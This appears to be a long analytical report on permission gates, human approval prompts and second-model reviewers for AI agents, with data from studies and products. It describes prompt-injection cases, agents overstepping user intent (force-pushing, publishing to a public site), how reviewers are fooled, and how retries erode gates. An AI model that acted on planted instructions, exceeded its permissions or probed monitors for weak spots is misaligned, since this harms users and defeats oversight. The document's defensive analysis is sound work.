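The user or a trusted service first approves a structured description of the task. When the agent proposes a new subgoal, it has to describe the subgoal in the same terms. Let L(g) be the set of call sequences that goal g still permits. A new goal g′ must satisfy:

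L(g′) ⊆ L(g)

The new goal can therefore remove permitted sequences but not add any. The gate also checks that the subgoal doesn't reach more resources, drop an obligation or make the task count as finished too early. In the deployment example, it rejects the new goal before the agent proposes sending traffic to the unreviewed code. The gate ignores the agent's written explanation for the change.

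If the agent splits a task between several workers, the gate also checks how their steps could interleave. If a policy or a relevant fact has changed since an earlier approval, the agent must get approval again. If the gate can't reach a decision, it blocks the agent's proposed change.

The system prevented every forbidden state in the 48 drifted workflows and let all 48 harmless ones finish. Its checks on resources and outdated approvals address the kinds of violation that a history of calls misses. Zhu and Wang also ran 32 cases through two existing programs that execute tool calls, and every decision matched the expected one.

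These results are good evidence that the mechanism works as designed. They are weaker evidence about everyday use, because the workflows had a small, fixed set of possible actions and facts. For an open-ended request such as "sort out our supplier problems", someone would first have to turn the request into a similar set of actions and facts, which the system doesn't do.

### Keeping the record complete and out of the agent's reach

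Every gate in this section can fail if a relevant event is missing from its record. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee that FORGE enforces its policy holds only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action and records events accurately. FORGE covers tool calls in several agent frameworks and requests made through two common web libraries, but code that opens a network connection directly can bypass it. If several agents work at once, the gate might also decide before an important event reaches the record, so FORGE waits until it has a record of every event that led to the proposed action.

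The agent must also be unable to change the record. If the invoice agent can use its shell to edit the file that stores the labels, it could mark the payroll as public and then email it. Zhu and Wang link each entry in their record to the previous one with a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, so that changes to old entries can be detected. The agent's own statements shouldn't count as evidence either. FORGE's rule for publishing code relies on the scanner's output, so the agent can't satisfy it by claiming that the scan passed.

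A restriction can also get lost between systems. Zhou and Zhang describe a policy that lets an agent send one summary to Alice. If the software turns this into a general permission to send email, the mail service will accept a message to Bob, even though the original policy was correct.

Finally, someone has to specify which outcomes are forbidden. Suppose the invoice agent archives last year's ledger and tries to delete the archive a month later. Even a gate with a perfect record of the agent's earlier calls would allow the deletion unless a rule required the company to keep at least one copy.

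## Asking a person to confirm

When no rule can settle a call in advance, the gate can hold it and ask a person. The bookkeeper may know, for example, that a supplier really has changed banks, even if nothing in the company's records shows it. To make use of that knowledge, a confirmation step has to do four things:

- choose which calls to hold
- show what the call will do
- apply the answer only to the call that the person saw
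- define what "don't ask again" permits

### Which actions to hold

Two properties of a call help to decide whether it is worth an interruption. *Reversibility* is how easily someone can undo the effect, and *reach* is how far the effect extends beyond the agent's workspace. Sensible choices for the invoice agent might be:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | What does it affect? | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
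| Edit a draft report in a folder with backups | yes | the work folder | allow |
| Email a question to the bookkeeper | no | one colleague | allow |
| Pay €200 to an approved supplier | only if the supplier returns it | an outside company | allow within the spending cap |
| Pay a new supplier | perhaps not | an outside company | ask |
| Delete an archived ledger | only if another copy exists | the company's records | ask |
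| Email the payroll to an outsider | no | every employee | refuse |

If every action that can't be undone needed approval, the agent would have to ask too often, because even a harmless email can't be unsent. Basing approval only on how far an action's effects reach would hold up every supplier payment. A company can also avoid some prompts by making actions reversible. If deleting a file only moves it to a folder that keeps it for 30 days, the bookkeeper doesn't need to approve each deletion.

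Products have used similar criteria for some time. Futurism quoted OpenAI's safety plan for Operator, an early agent that controlled a web browser. Under the plan, Operator would ask before taking significant actions, such as submitting an order or sending an email.

Users also seem to judge requests by the kind of access involved. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, but 61.7% would never let an agent have sensitive data. Their caution about sensitive data is reasonable, because an agent that reads the payroll could later leak it, even though reading it changes nothing.

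A gate that holds calls according to their consequences needs information about what each tool can do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a language model sort tools into categories such as spending, sending and deleting, using only their names, descriptions and argument lists. In a simulation that banned one category at a time, the gate failed to stop 14% of the tools in the banned category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

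Yan also tested whether people can choose the categories themselves. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. Another group decided only on actions that a model passed to them. The third group began by setting a rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of consequence.

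| Group | Average prompts per person | Out-of-task actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Decided every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Decided what a model passed on | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Wrote their own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When the prompts came, they approved two-thirds of the out-of-task actions. Fewer prompts therefore didn't make people stricter, at least in a session this short. Even the people who decided every action spent only about two and a half minutes doing so. The comparison is weaker because some of the rule-writing group joined after random assignment had ended. Approving an out-of-task action is also not always a mistake. Of the people who decided every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but few would mind.

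### What the prompt shows

A typical permission prompt in Claude Code has a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`) and a choice of answers. This is enough for a familiar command, but it is hard to tell what many commands will do just by reading them.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

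People also don't read everything they see. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. Only 31.8% check which file a request names. Designers should probably assume that people will read only one line, and use that line to say what the action will do.

### Tying the answer to the exact call

Suppose the bookkeeper approves an email to the auditor with `report.csv` attached. If the gate records only that the bookkeeper approved an email, the agent can still change the recipient. If it also records the recipient and the file name, the agent can replace the file's contents. The gate therefore has to record everything the bookkeeper relied on and compare it with the call just before the call runs:

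```
tool:      send_email
to:        auditor@audit-firm.example
file:      report.csv, fingerprint 9f2c41
valid:     once, within 10 minutes
```

The fingerprint is a hash of the file's contents, so a different file would fail the comparison. If anything has changed, the gate has to prompt the person again.

European Union payment law already requires this kind of match. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), when a payer has to authenticate an online payment, the payment provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The payer's approval produces a code that is specific to both, so changing either invalidates it. The provider may accept each code only once.

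Approval for agents is often looser. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), ChatGPT Actions and a common LangChain function tie approval to the tool in general, not to the literal command. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues approved an action expecting one result, but the agent did something else.

### What "don't ask again" covers

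A lasting approval is a new allow rule, which the user writes with one click and usually in the middle of other work. The scope varies a great deal:

| Setting | What the user accepts | What then runs without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, shell command | "don't ask again for `npm test *`" | `npm test` with any arguments, in future sessions in that repository |
| Zed, a code editor, some built-in tools | "always" for a pattern | any call that fits the pattern |
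| Zed, tools from a Model Context Protocol server | "always" for the tool | any call to that tool |
| EU payments, trusted payee | a list of payees | payments to anyone on the list |
| EU payments, recurring | a series of payments | the same amount to the same payee |

If the invoice agent's `send_payment` came from a Model Context Protocol server, the only lasting approval that Zed's *Tool Permissions* describes would cover every future payment, whatever the amount or recipient. The EU's exemption for recurring payments is much narrower. Its exemption for small online payments covers payments of at most €30, and the provider can skip authentication only while the earlier payments since the last full check total no more than €100 or number no more than five. The European Commission thus lets people skip repeated checks while still limiting what they can lose. A similar option for the bookkeeper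 might be "don't ask again for payments to supplier 0417 up to €1,500 this month".

Claude Code offers lasting approval only when the prompt can show everything that approval would allow. If the user accepts it for a command with several parts, the software saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval, up to five rules. Anthropic also fixed a problem in earlier versions where pressing Shift+Tab while typing a comment on a file change approved that action for the rest of the session and discarded the comment.

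Some systems also learn rules from a user's past approvals. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approval as a stable preference. A third of their respondents said they had become less careful about requests over time, so a system that learns from their clicks could permanently allow actions they approved only because they were tired.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

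Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In one week of data from the command-line version of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, 15.8% of tool calls led to a permission prompt, and users said yes to 97.1% of the prompts (Giri and Raina, 2026, *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*). At those rates, users would be interrupted 158 times in 1,000 tool calls and would refuse about five of them.

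Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with prompts off, as did 13.4% of the Kiro sessions. Sixty-two percent of Claude Code users have turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

It is tempting to conclude that people approve without thinking, but the approval rate can't establish this on its own. Let p be the share of requests that the user ought to refuse, U the share of those that the user approves anyway, and L the share of legitimate requests that the user approves. The overall approval rate is:

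A = (1 − p) × L + p × U

Two very different reviewers can have the same A. Here are two invented ones, each with 1,000 requests:

| | Harmful requests | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Careless reviewer | 10 | 1 | 29 | 97% |

If agents rarely propose anything harmful, even a perfect reviewer will approve nearly everything.

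As further evidence, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. This shows that users don't approve everything, but plans are also easier to disagree with. A user may reject a plan because it is too complicated, which is seldom a reason to refuse a single command such as `npm test`.

### What coding-agent users say they do

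*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents and found that 64% often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

Even among respondents who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. This second gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

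These habits are self-reported, and some of them are reasonable. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without studying it saves time and adds little risk. The survey also didn't ask which actions people had already put on an allowlist. Some developers may also rely on watching the agent and stepping in, which 57% said they do. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes usage data from Anthropic that only modestly supports this. Experienced users let Claude Code run with fewer approvals than new users do, but they don't intervene much more often.

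The survey also helps explain why people push back on plans. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. People have strong views about what they want done, and it may be better to ask about that before the agent starts. But an approved plan doesn't restrict the agent on its own, so the gate still has to check later calls against the plan.

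### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Measuring how many harmful requests people approve requires planting one and recording the response. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about how they responded to permission prompts.

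Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic also tested the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode on the same commands.

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%. The published counts are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

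| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, including only six of the 116 that the classifier alone missed.

Testers also went from blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This pattern fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as requests pile up. But Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to show the planted command, so part of the drop could come from differences between testers, since those who click through prompts quickly reach the fiftieth sooner.

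The setting probably made people less careful than they would be at work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and they may have assumed that a test environment was safe. Paid testers also have a reason to finish quickly. The bookkeeper would presumably check a payment more carefully if it came from the company's real account.

The 89% also needs some caution because Anthropic had an interest in the outcome: it published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default on several plans. Anthropic also didn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this experiment, and a high block rate means little without that number.

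Even so, these limits don't easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points, and "clearly dangerous" commands should have been the easy cases. People probably miss most dangerous commands when they are rare and arrive among dozens of routine ones. People did much better in Yan's study, where those who decided every action blocked 59.6% of the out-of-task ones. In that study, more than a third of the requests were out-of-task, every request came with a plain-language description, and the session ended after 18 actions. The tasks in the two studies were too different to establish which of these factors mattered most.

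### When the evidence is in earlier steps

Even a fully attentive person can't detect a violation that builds up over several calls if the prompt shows only the next one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case much like the earlier example of the auditor's report. The user wants the outside auditor to receive only summary totals, but planted text in a supplier's note leads the agent to fill `report.csv` with raw invoice rows. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine when the agent asks for permission to email the file.

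The proposed Cumulative Consent Ledger is a prompt that describes the combined result of the pending action and the steps before it. It quotes the user's original restriction, names the exact tool, file and recipient, and states the effect in a line or two, for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reader can open the recorded events behind that statement. The reader then judges whether the effect breaks the restriction.

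Hossain and colleagues compared it with three simpler prompts. They recruited 80 volunteers, 20 for each prompt, and every volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. That gave 960 decisions:

| What the prompt showed | Violations approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
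| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized by the ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two prompts, the log and the ledger, contained the same facts, so the difference between them measures the effect of organizing those facts. After adjustment, the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The ledger may therefore be no better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals, although people decided faster with it.

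People with the ledger still approved 22 of the 80 cumulative violations they saw, compared with 29 of 80 for people with the log. On violations that depended on a chain of several steps, each group approved 7 of 30. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files. The volunteers also knew their job was to review requests, and half the requests were bad. At work, where violations are much rarer, they would probably miss more.

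### The monitor behind the ledger

The ledger's statements come from a monitor that records the agent's actual calls and tracks which files came from which data. In the study with volunteers, these statements were always correct. Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately on 120 staged violations. It flagged 107 (89.2%), missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to decide on the other six. On 120 harmless cases, it raised five false alarms and was undecided on two.

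They also used the monitor as a gate that blocked both violations and undecided cases, with no person involved. Each row covers 120 runs under attack and 120 harmless ones:

| Model running the agent | Unsafe effects without the gate | With it | Harmless tasks completed without the gate | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 (43.3%) | 6 (5.0%) | 104 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58 (48.3%) | 7 (5.8%) | 110 | 106 |

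Both models are small and far behind today's best, so the rates without a gate don't indicate how often a current agent would fall for such attacks. The tests that removed parts of the monitor are more informative. The full monitor detected 86.2% of the cumulative violations, compared with 20.0% without its memory of earlier steps and 37.5% without the user's own instructions to compare against. General warnings about sensitive actions are therefore a poor substitute for checking actions against what the user asked for.

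The monitor also needs a complete record. When part of the event data was missing, it detected 63.8% of cumulative violations, and blocking every undecided case cut completion of harmless tasks to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending undecided cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. This is a better use of the bookkeeper's time than approving actions the gate could handle automatically.

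A wrong statement could be worse than none. If the monitor fails to track where `report.csv` came from, the prompt may reassure the bookkeeper about a file that should worry them. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should include deliberately wrong statements to test whether people catch them.

### A prompt for the invoice agent

Put together, these findings suggest a prompt like this one for the auditor's email:

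```
You asked:   Send the auditor summary totals only.
Next step:   Email report.csv to the auditor.
Effect:      The file contains 212 rows copied from raw invoices.
             Nobody can recall the email once it is sent.
Evidence:    step 3 (copied rows), step 4 (wrote report.csv)

[Send this file once]   [Don't send this file]
[Don't send the auditor any raw invoice data]
```

Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people distinguish between rejecting one action and ruling out an entire approach, which is why the prompt has two refusals. If the bookkeeper can only refuse this file, the agent may put the same rows into another file and ask again. They also recommend stating clearly whether an action is reversible, which the prompt does in its second line on the effect.

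At the ledger's median of 33 seconds per decision, 50 prompts this detailed would take almost 28 minutes, and the bookkeeper would probably start skimming well before the end. The company should reserve these prompts for the few calls that are hard to undo, reach outside the company and fall under no clear rule. It can allow or refuse the rest automatically and log them for later review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% said they log or audit what their agents do.

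Grouping related calls can also help. The gate can list nine payments of €1,200 in a single prompt, with their total next to the bookkeeper's €10,000 limit, instead of asking about each payment separately. EU payment rules allow one approval for a batch, as long as it is specific to the total amount and the named payees.

Grouping doesn't work for steps that are weeks apart, such as archiving the ledger and later deleting the archive. When confirming the deletion, the bookkeeper needs to know that no other copy exists, so the gate has to check for one before it shows the prompt.

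## Letting a second model decide

People approve most dangerous commands that appear among dozens of routine ones, so several companies have turned approval over to a model. During 2026, four widely used coding agents gained a *reviewer*, a second language model that examines a call before it runs and decides in the user's place whether to allow it.

Anthropic launched its version, auto mode, on March 24, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI added Auto-review to Codex in late April. Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14. Current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan, in the terminal and the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. GitHub made assisted permissions generally available for Copilot, its coding agent, on October 26 (GitHub, 2026), and Amazon launched "Approve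 for me" in Kiro on November 10.

| Product | What reaches the reviewer | Possible answers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | calls that no rule settles, except reads and edits in the work folder | allow, block | default |
| Codex, Auto-review | requests that would otherwise wait for a person, mostly to go beyond the sandbox | approve, deny | a setting |
| Copilot, assisted permissions | requests to run a command, use a file path or open a web address | approve, ask the user | one of several modes |
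| Kiro, "Approve for me" | actions that no rule covers | approve, block, ask the user | off by default |

Copilot's reviewer can't block anything. If it wrongly flags a harmless command, the user gets the same approval prompt they would have gotten without the reviewer. Claude Code reports a block to the agent, which can try another approach without interrupting anyone. This suits an agent that runs overnight, but a wrong block can make it waste time on an unnecessary workaround.

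### Auto mode's order of decisions

Auto mode puts each call through up to four steps and stops at the first one that settles the matter:

1. *Fixed rules.* Claude Code applies the user's deny, ask and allow rules. It suspends broad allow rules, such as those for interpreters. Edits to certain protected files, such as the scripts that run when a shell starts, go to the classifier even if an allow rule covers them.
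2. *Free actions.* Reads and edits inside the project folder run without review, since the user can inspect and undo edits with version control.
3. *A fast filter.* The classifier receives everything else and answers only "block" or "allow". Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. *A reasoning check.* If the filter flags a call, the same model receives the same input with a different final instruction, and reasons about the call before it decides.

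Most calls never reach the fourth step, which limits the compute spent on reasoning. Anthropic described steps 3 and 4 in March, and the classifier has changed since. It now runs on a newer model. In most sessions, it scores each action on an internal severity scale without writing an explanation, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*.

The first two steps can let combinations of calls skip the classifier. If a rule allows `npm test`, the agent can edit the tests and then run them without the classifier reviewing either call. The `classifyAllShell` setting prevents this by sending every shell command to the classifier, which adds a short wait each time.

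### What the reviewer receives

Claude Code gives the classifier the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's written instructions for the agent. It removes the agent's own explanations, including arguments such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier" that might lead the classifier to a bad decision.

It also removes tool results, because they can contain planted instructions. If a web page contains an instruction to send a file of passwords to some address, the classifier doesn't receive the page, only the agent's attempt to send the passwords, which the user didn't request.

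Anthropic tested a version with the explanations and tool results left in, and it did worse on overeager actions. A longer transcript is harder to judge and gives the agent's framing more influence.

The drawback is that the classifier lacks information about where values came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job `abc123`, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that ID in a search or made it up. For the invoice agent, an account number copied from the payee list would look the same as one copied from a forged invoice. Anthropic also leaves read-only lookups out of the classifier's input. If the agent opened the payroll with its file-reading tool and wrote some figures into `delivery-notes.txt`, the classifier would receive the figures but no record that the agent had read the payroll.

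Anthropic has patched some of these gaps by having ordinary software give the classifier facts. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code runs `git status` itself and passes the result to the classifier. Developers can attach notes to a tool's result for the classifier. A separate probe scans tool results before the agent receives them and adds a warning to anything that looks like an injection.

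Agents that delegate work need further checks. An instruction from one agent to another looks like a user message to the classifier, so everything the second agent does would appear authorized. Auto mode therefore reviews the task when the first agent hands it over, then the second agent's actions, and then the second agent's whole history before the first agent receives its report.

Codex uses nearly the opposite design. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, its reviewer receives tool results and the agent's visible updates, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and can run its own read-only checks. The reviewer could therefore find out where an account number came from, but text planted in a tool result can also reach it.

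### The error rates at launch

In March, Anthropic published results for auto mode on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls by staff) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning check cut wrong blocks from 850 to 40 but raised missed leaks from 18 to 57. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because users would go back to running without any checks if the reviewer blocked one harmless call in twelve.

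The 17% miss rate is the most important number and also the least certain. It comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came only from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent force-pushed, which overwrites the history on the server. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier.

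Consent is harder to judge than danger because the command itself doesn't show whether the user agreed to it. People usually state a goal and leave the method to the agent, so nearly any step towards the goal can look authorized. If the bookkeeper says "sort out the Acme invoice", a payment to a new bank account is clearly risky, but it is less clear whether the request covers it. A test version of the classifier that received tool calls without user messages missed the fewest dangerous actions, presumably because it couldn't mistake a user's words for consent. It also blocked actions that users had clearly requested. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

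### Which blocks a user can lift

The classifier's current rules spell out how much a user's words can permit. They come in three lists, all written in ordinary prose: hard denials, soft denials and exceptions. Let H(c), S(c) and E(c) mean that call c falls under each of these, and let I(c) mean that the user's message specifically describes c. Anthropic's order of precedence then amounts to this:

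blocked(c) ⇔ H(c) ∨ (S(c) ∧ ¬E(c) ∧ ¬I(c))

Force-pushing is a soft denial, so the outcome depends on what the user said:

| The user's message | Force-push of the current branch |
|---|---|
| "clean up the repo" | blocked |
| "you can force-push" | blocked, because it names no branch |
| "force-push this branch" | allowed |
| the same approval, given for an earlier force-push | blocked, unless the user made it a standing approval |

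Requiring the user to name both the action and its target should reduce misses like those in March, but people will have to repeat themselves more often.

No message can lift a hard denial. The built-in one covers sending data such as code or secrets outside the company, and a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. But a hard denial is less certain than an ordinary deny rule, which compares text and acts before the classifier runs, because a model has to recognize that the call falls under the hard denial. Soft denials are weaker still as company policy, because a developer can override one with a personal exception.

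An administrator can also accidentally delete the built-in rule against data leaks by writing a new list of hard denials without the marker `"$defaults"`.

Users can also tighten the rules in conversation. If a user writes "don't push until I review", the classifier blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow, even if the agent concludes that the review has happened. The classifier would now also check the agent's actions against a code freeze like Lemkin's. However, the ban exists only in the transcript, which Claude Code shortens in long sessions to save space. If the user's message is removed, the ban no longer applies. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must hold.

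### Limits on repeated refusals

A gate with an error rate gets weaker each time an agent tries again. If the classifier misses a dangerous call with probability m, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is:

1 − (1 − m)ᵏ

If attempts were independent, the 17% miss rate from March would give an agent a 43% chance of getting at least one of three attempts past the classifier, and a 98% chance with 20 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because the classifier tends to give the same answer to the same call, but an agent that keeps changing its approach comes closer to these figures.

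Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and users can't change either limit. Claude Code then goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. The final safeguard is therefore the same kind of prompt that auto mode replaced, though users may give it more attention when it is rare and follows several blocks. If nobody is there to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on with other work.

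Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Kiro goes back to asking the user after three consecutive steps with a blocked action. These limits also help when the reviewer wrongly blocks harmless calls. After one such mistake the agent only has to retry, and repeated mistakes soon bring the decision to a person.

### The tests behind the August default

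When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it published several new tests besides the experiment with 1,053 testers. Anthropic ran or arranged all of them, and each sampled something different.

For one test, Anthropic brought in Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, for two weeks. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the ones that got past the classifier. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo retested the classifier on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. It now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had caught.

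The miss rate across both sets of attacks fell from 12% to 7%. These figures include the attacks Anthropic had studied, so the result on the unseen attacks is better evidence that the improvement extends to new attacks. Anthropic did not report whether the stricter classifier also blocked more harmless actions. Apollo built the attacks to find weak points, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

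Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. The company wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times per model. A successful attack would have leaked data, stolen money or obtained a password:

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | With the product's reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% for each model |
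| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The absence of successful attacks in 720 attempts per model is little evidence of how well auto mode itself works. Without it, the three Claude models fell for only about two attacks in 2,160 attempts, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. Codex's reviewer had many more attacks to stop, and it cut the successful ones from 137 to 42. The products' results differ mostly because the agents' own models were not equally good at resisting attacks.

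Ten runs of the same scenario also tend to give similar results, so the effective sample size is closer to 72 than to 720. With no successes in 72 scenarios, up to about 4% of such scenarios could still be dangerous. The test used versions from July and a plain browser tool without either company's browser safeguards. OpenAI also updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

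The remaining comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. The auto-mode rate was lower at every level of severity.

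This is the only one of the tests that measures harm in everyday work, but it can't establish that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 10% of manual sessions and 30% of auto-mode sessions, the harmful flagged sessions would make up 0.63% of all manual sessions and 0.72% of all auto-mode sessions, a slightly lower rate for manual approval. Anthropic did not publish the share of sessions flagged in each mode, so this possibility can't be ruled out.

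### Figures for Codex, Kiro and Copilot

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's internal use of its reviewer with a typical set of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, so they needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After those denials, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. In manual mode, all 720 actions would have interrupted someone.

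They also tested the reviewer on synthetic cases. It denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections aimed at running an attacker's code or stealing data. When they included attacks that delete or tamper with data, the denial rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2%, although they judged most of the additional misses not serious.

The reviewer also approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved. This is good evidence that it won't annoy people, but weak evidence of good judgement, because users approve almost everything.

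Amazon has published figures on how often Kiro's reviewer interrupts users, but not on how often it makes mistakes. Giri and Raina report that in a week of internal use, Kiro's permission rules settled about 70% of actions and the reviewer handled the rest. The reviewer usually took less than a second, sent about 2% of its cases to the user and blocked under 1%. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Copilot lets AI approve its own terminal commands*, notes that GitHub has published neither the criteria for a "clearly safe" request nor how often users overrule Copilot's reviewer. A company that turns on assisted permissions has to measure the error rate itself, for example by planting harmless copies of dangerous commands.

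### Judgement without a guarantee

A second model can make distinctions that rules on arguments can't express. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A rule blocking that site would also block users who want to share code there, and it would miss similar sites that aren't on the list. The second model could compare the destination with the user's request. It can also consider the contents of a script that the agent wrote earlier in the session, whereas a command rule checks only the script's name.

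Trębacz and colleagues write that their reviewer "sacrifices determinism for expressivity". A model's answer can change with the wording of its input, and attackers can search for wording that gets a harmful action approved. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system ever to offer firm guarantees. They also warn against relying on it to catch a model that deliberately hides its aims, since such a model could make a harmful request look routine or do the damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

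A reviewer with the transcript can compare a call with earlier ones, which a memoryless gate can't do. It could detect that the ninth payment of €1,200 breaks the bookkeeper's limit, though a running total would do this with less compute and without miscounting. The reviewer has no record of last month's session, when the agent archived the ledger. It is also given only one run, so it can't detect the scheduling leak that most models recognized when given two runs side by side.

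Companies therefore keep exact checks around the reviewer. OpenAI runs its own long-lived agents with Auto-review alongside sandboxes, monitoring and separate identities for agents. The invoice agent's payee list and spending cap should stay in ordinary code, with deny rules for anything that must never happen. The reviewer is more useful for shell commands and outgoing files, where no short list covers the legitimate cases.

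The company also has to decide what happens when the reviewer returns no verdict. Reddy and colleagues' airline gates let a call through if the gate crashed. When Anthropic's server reviews a session and returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code blocks the action. This is safer, but an outage can stop the agent's work. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions.
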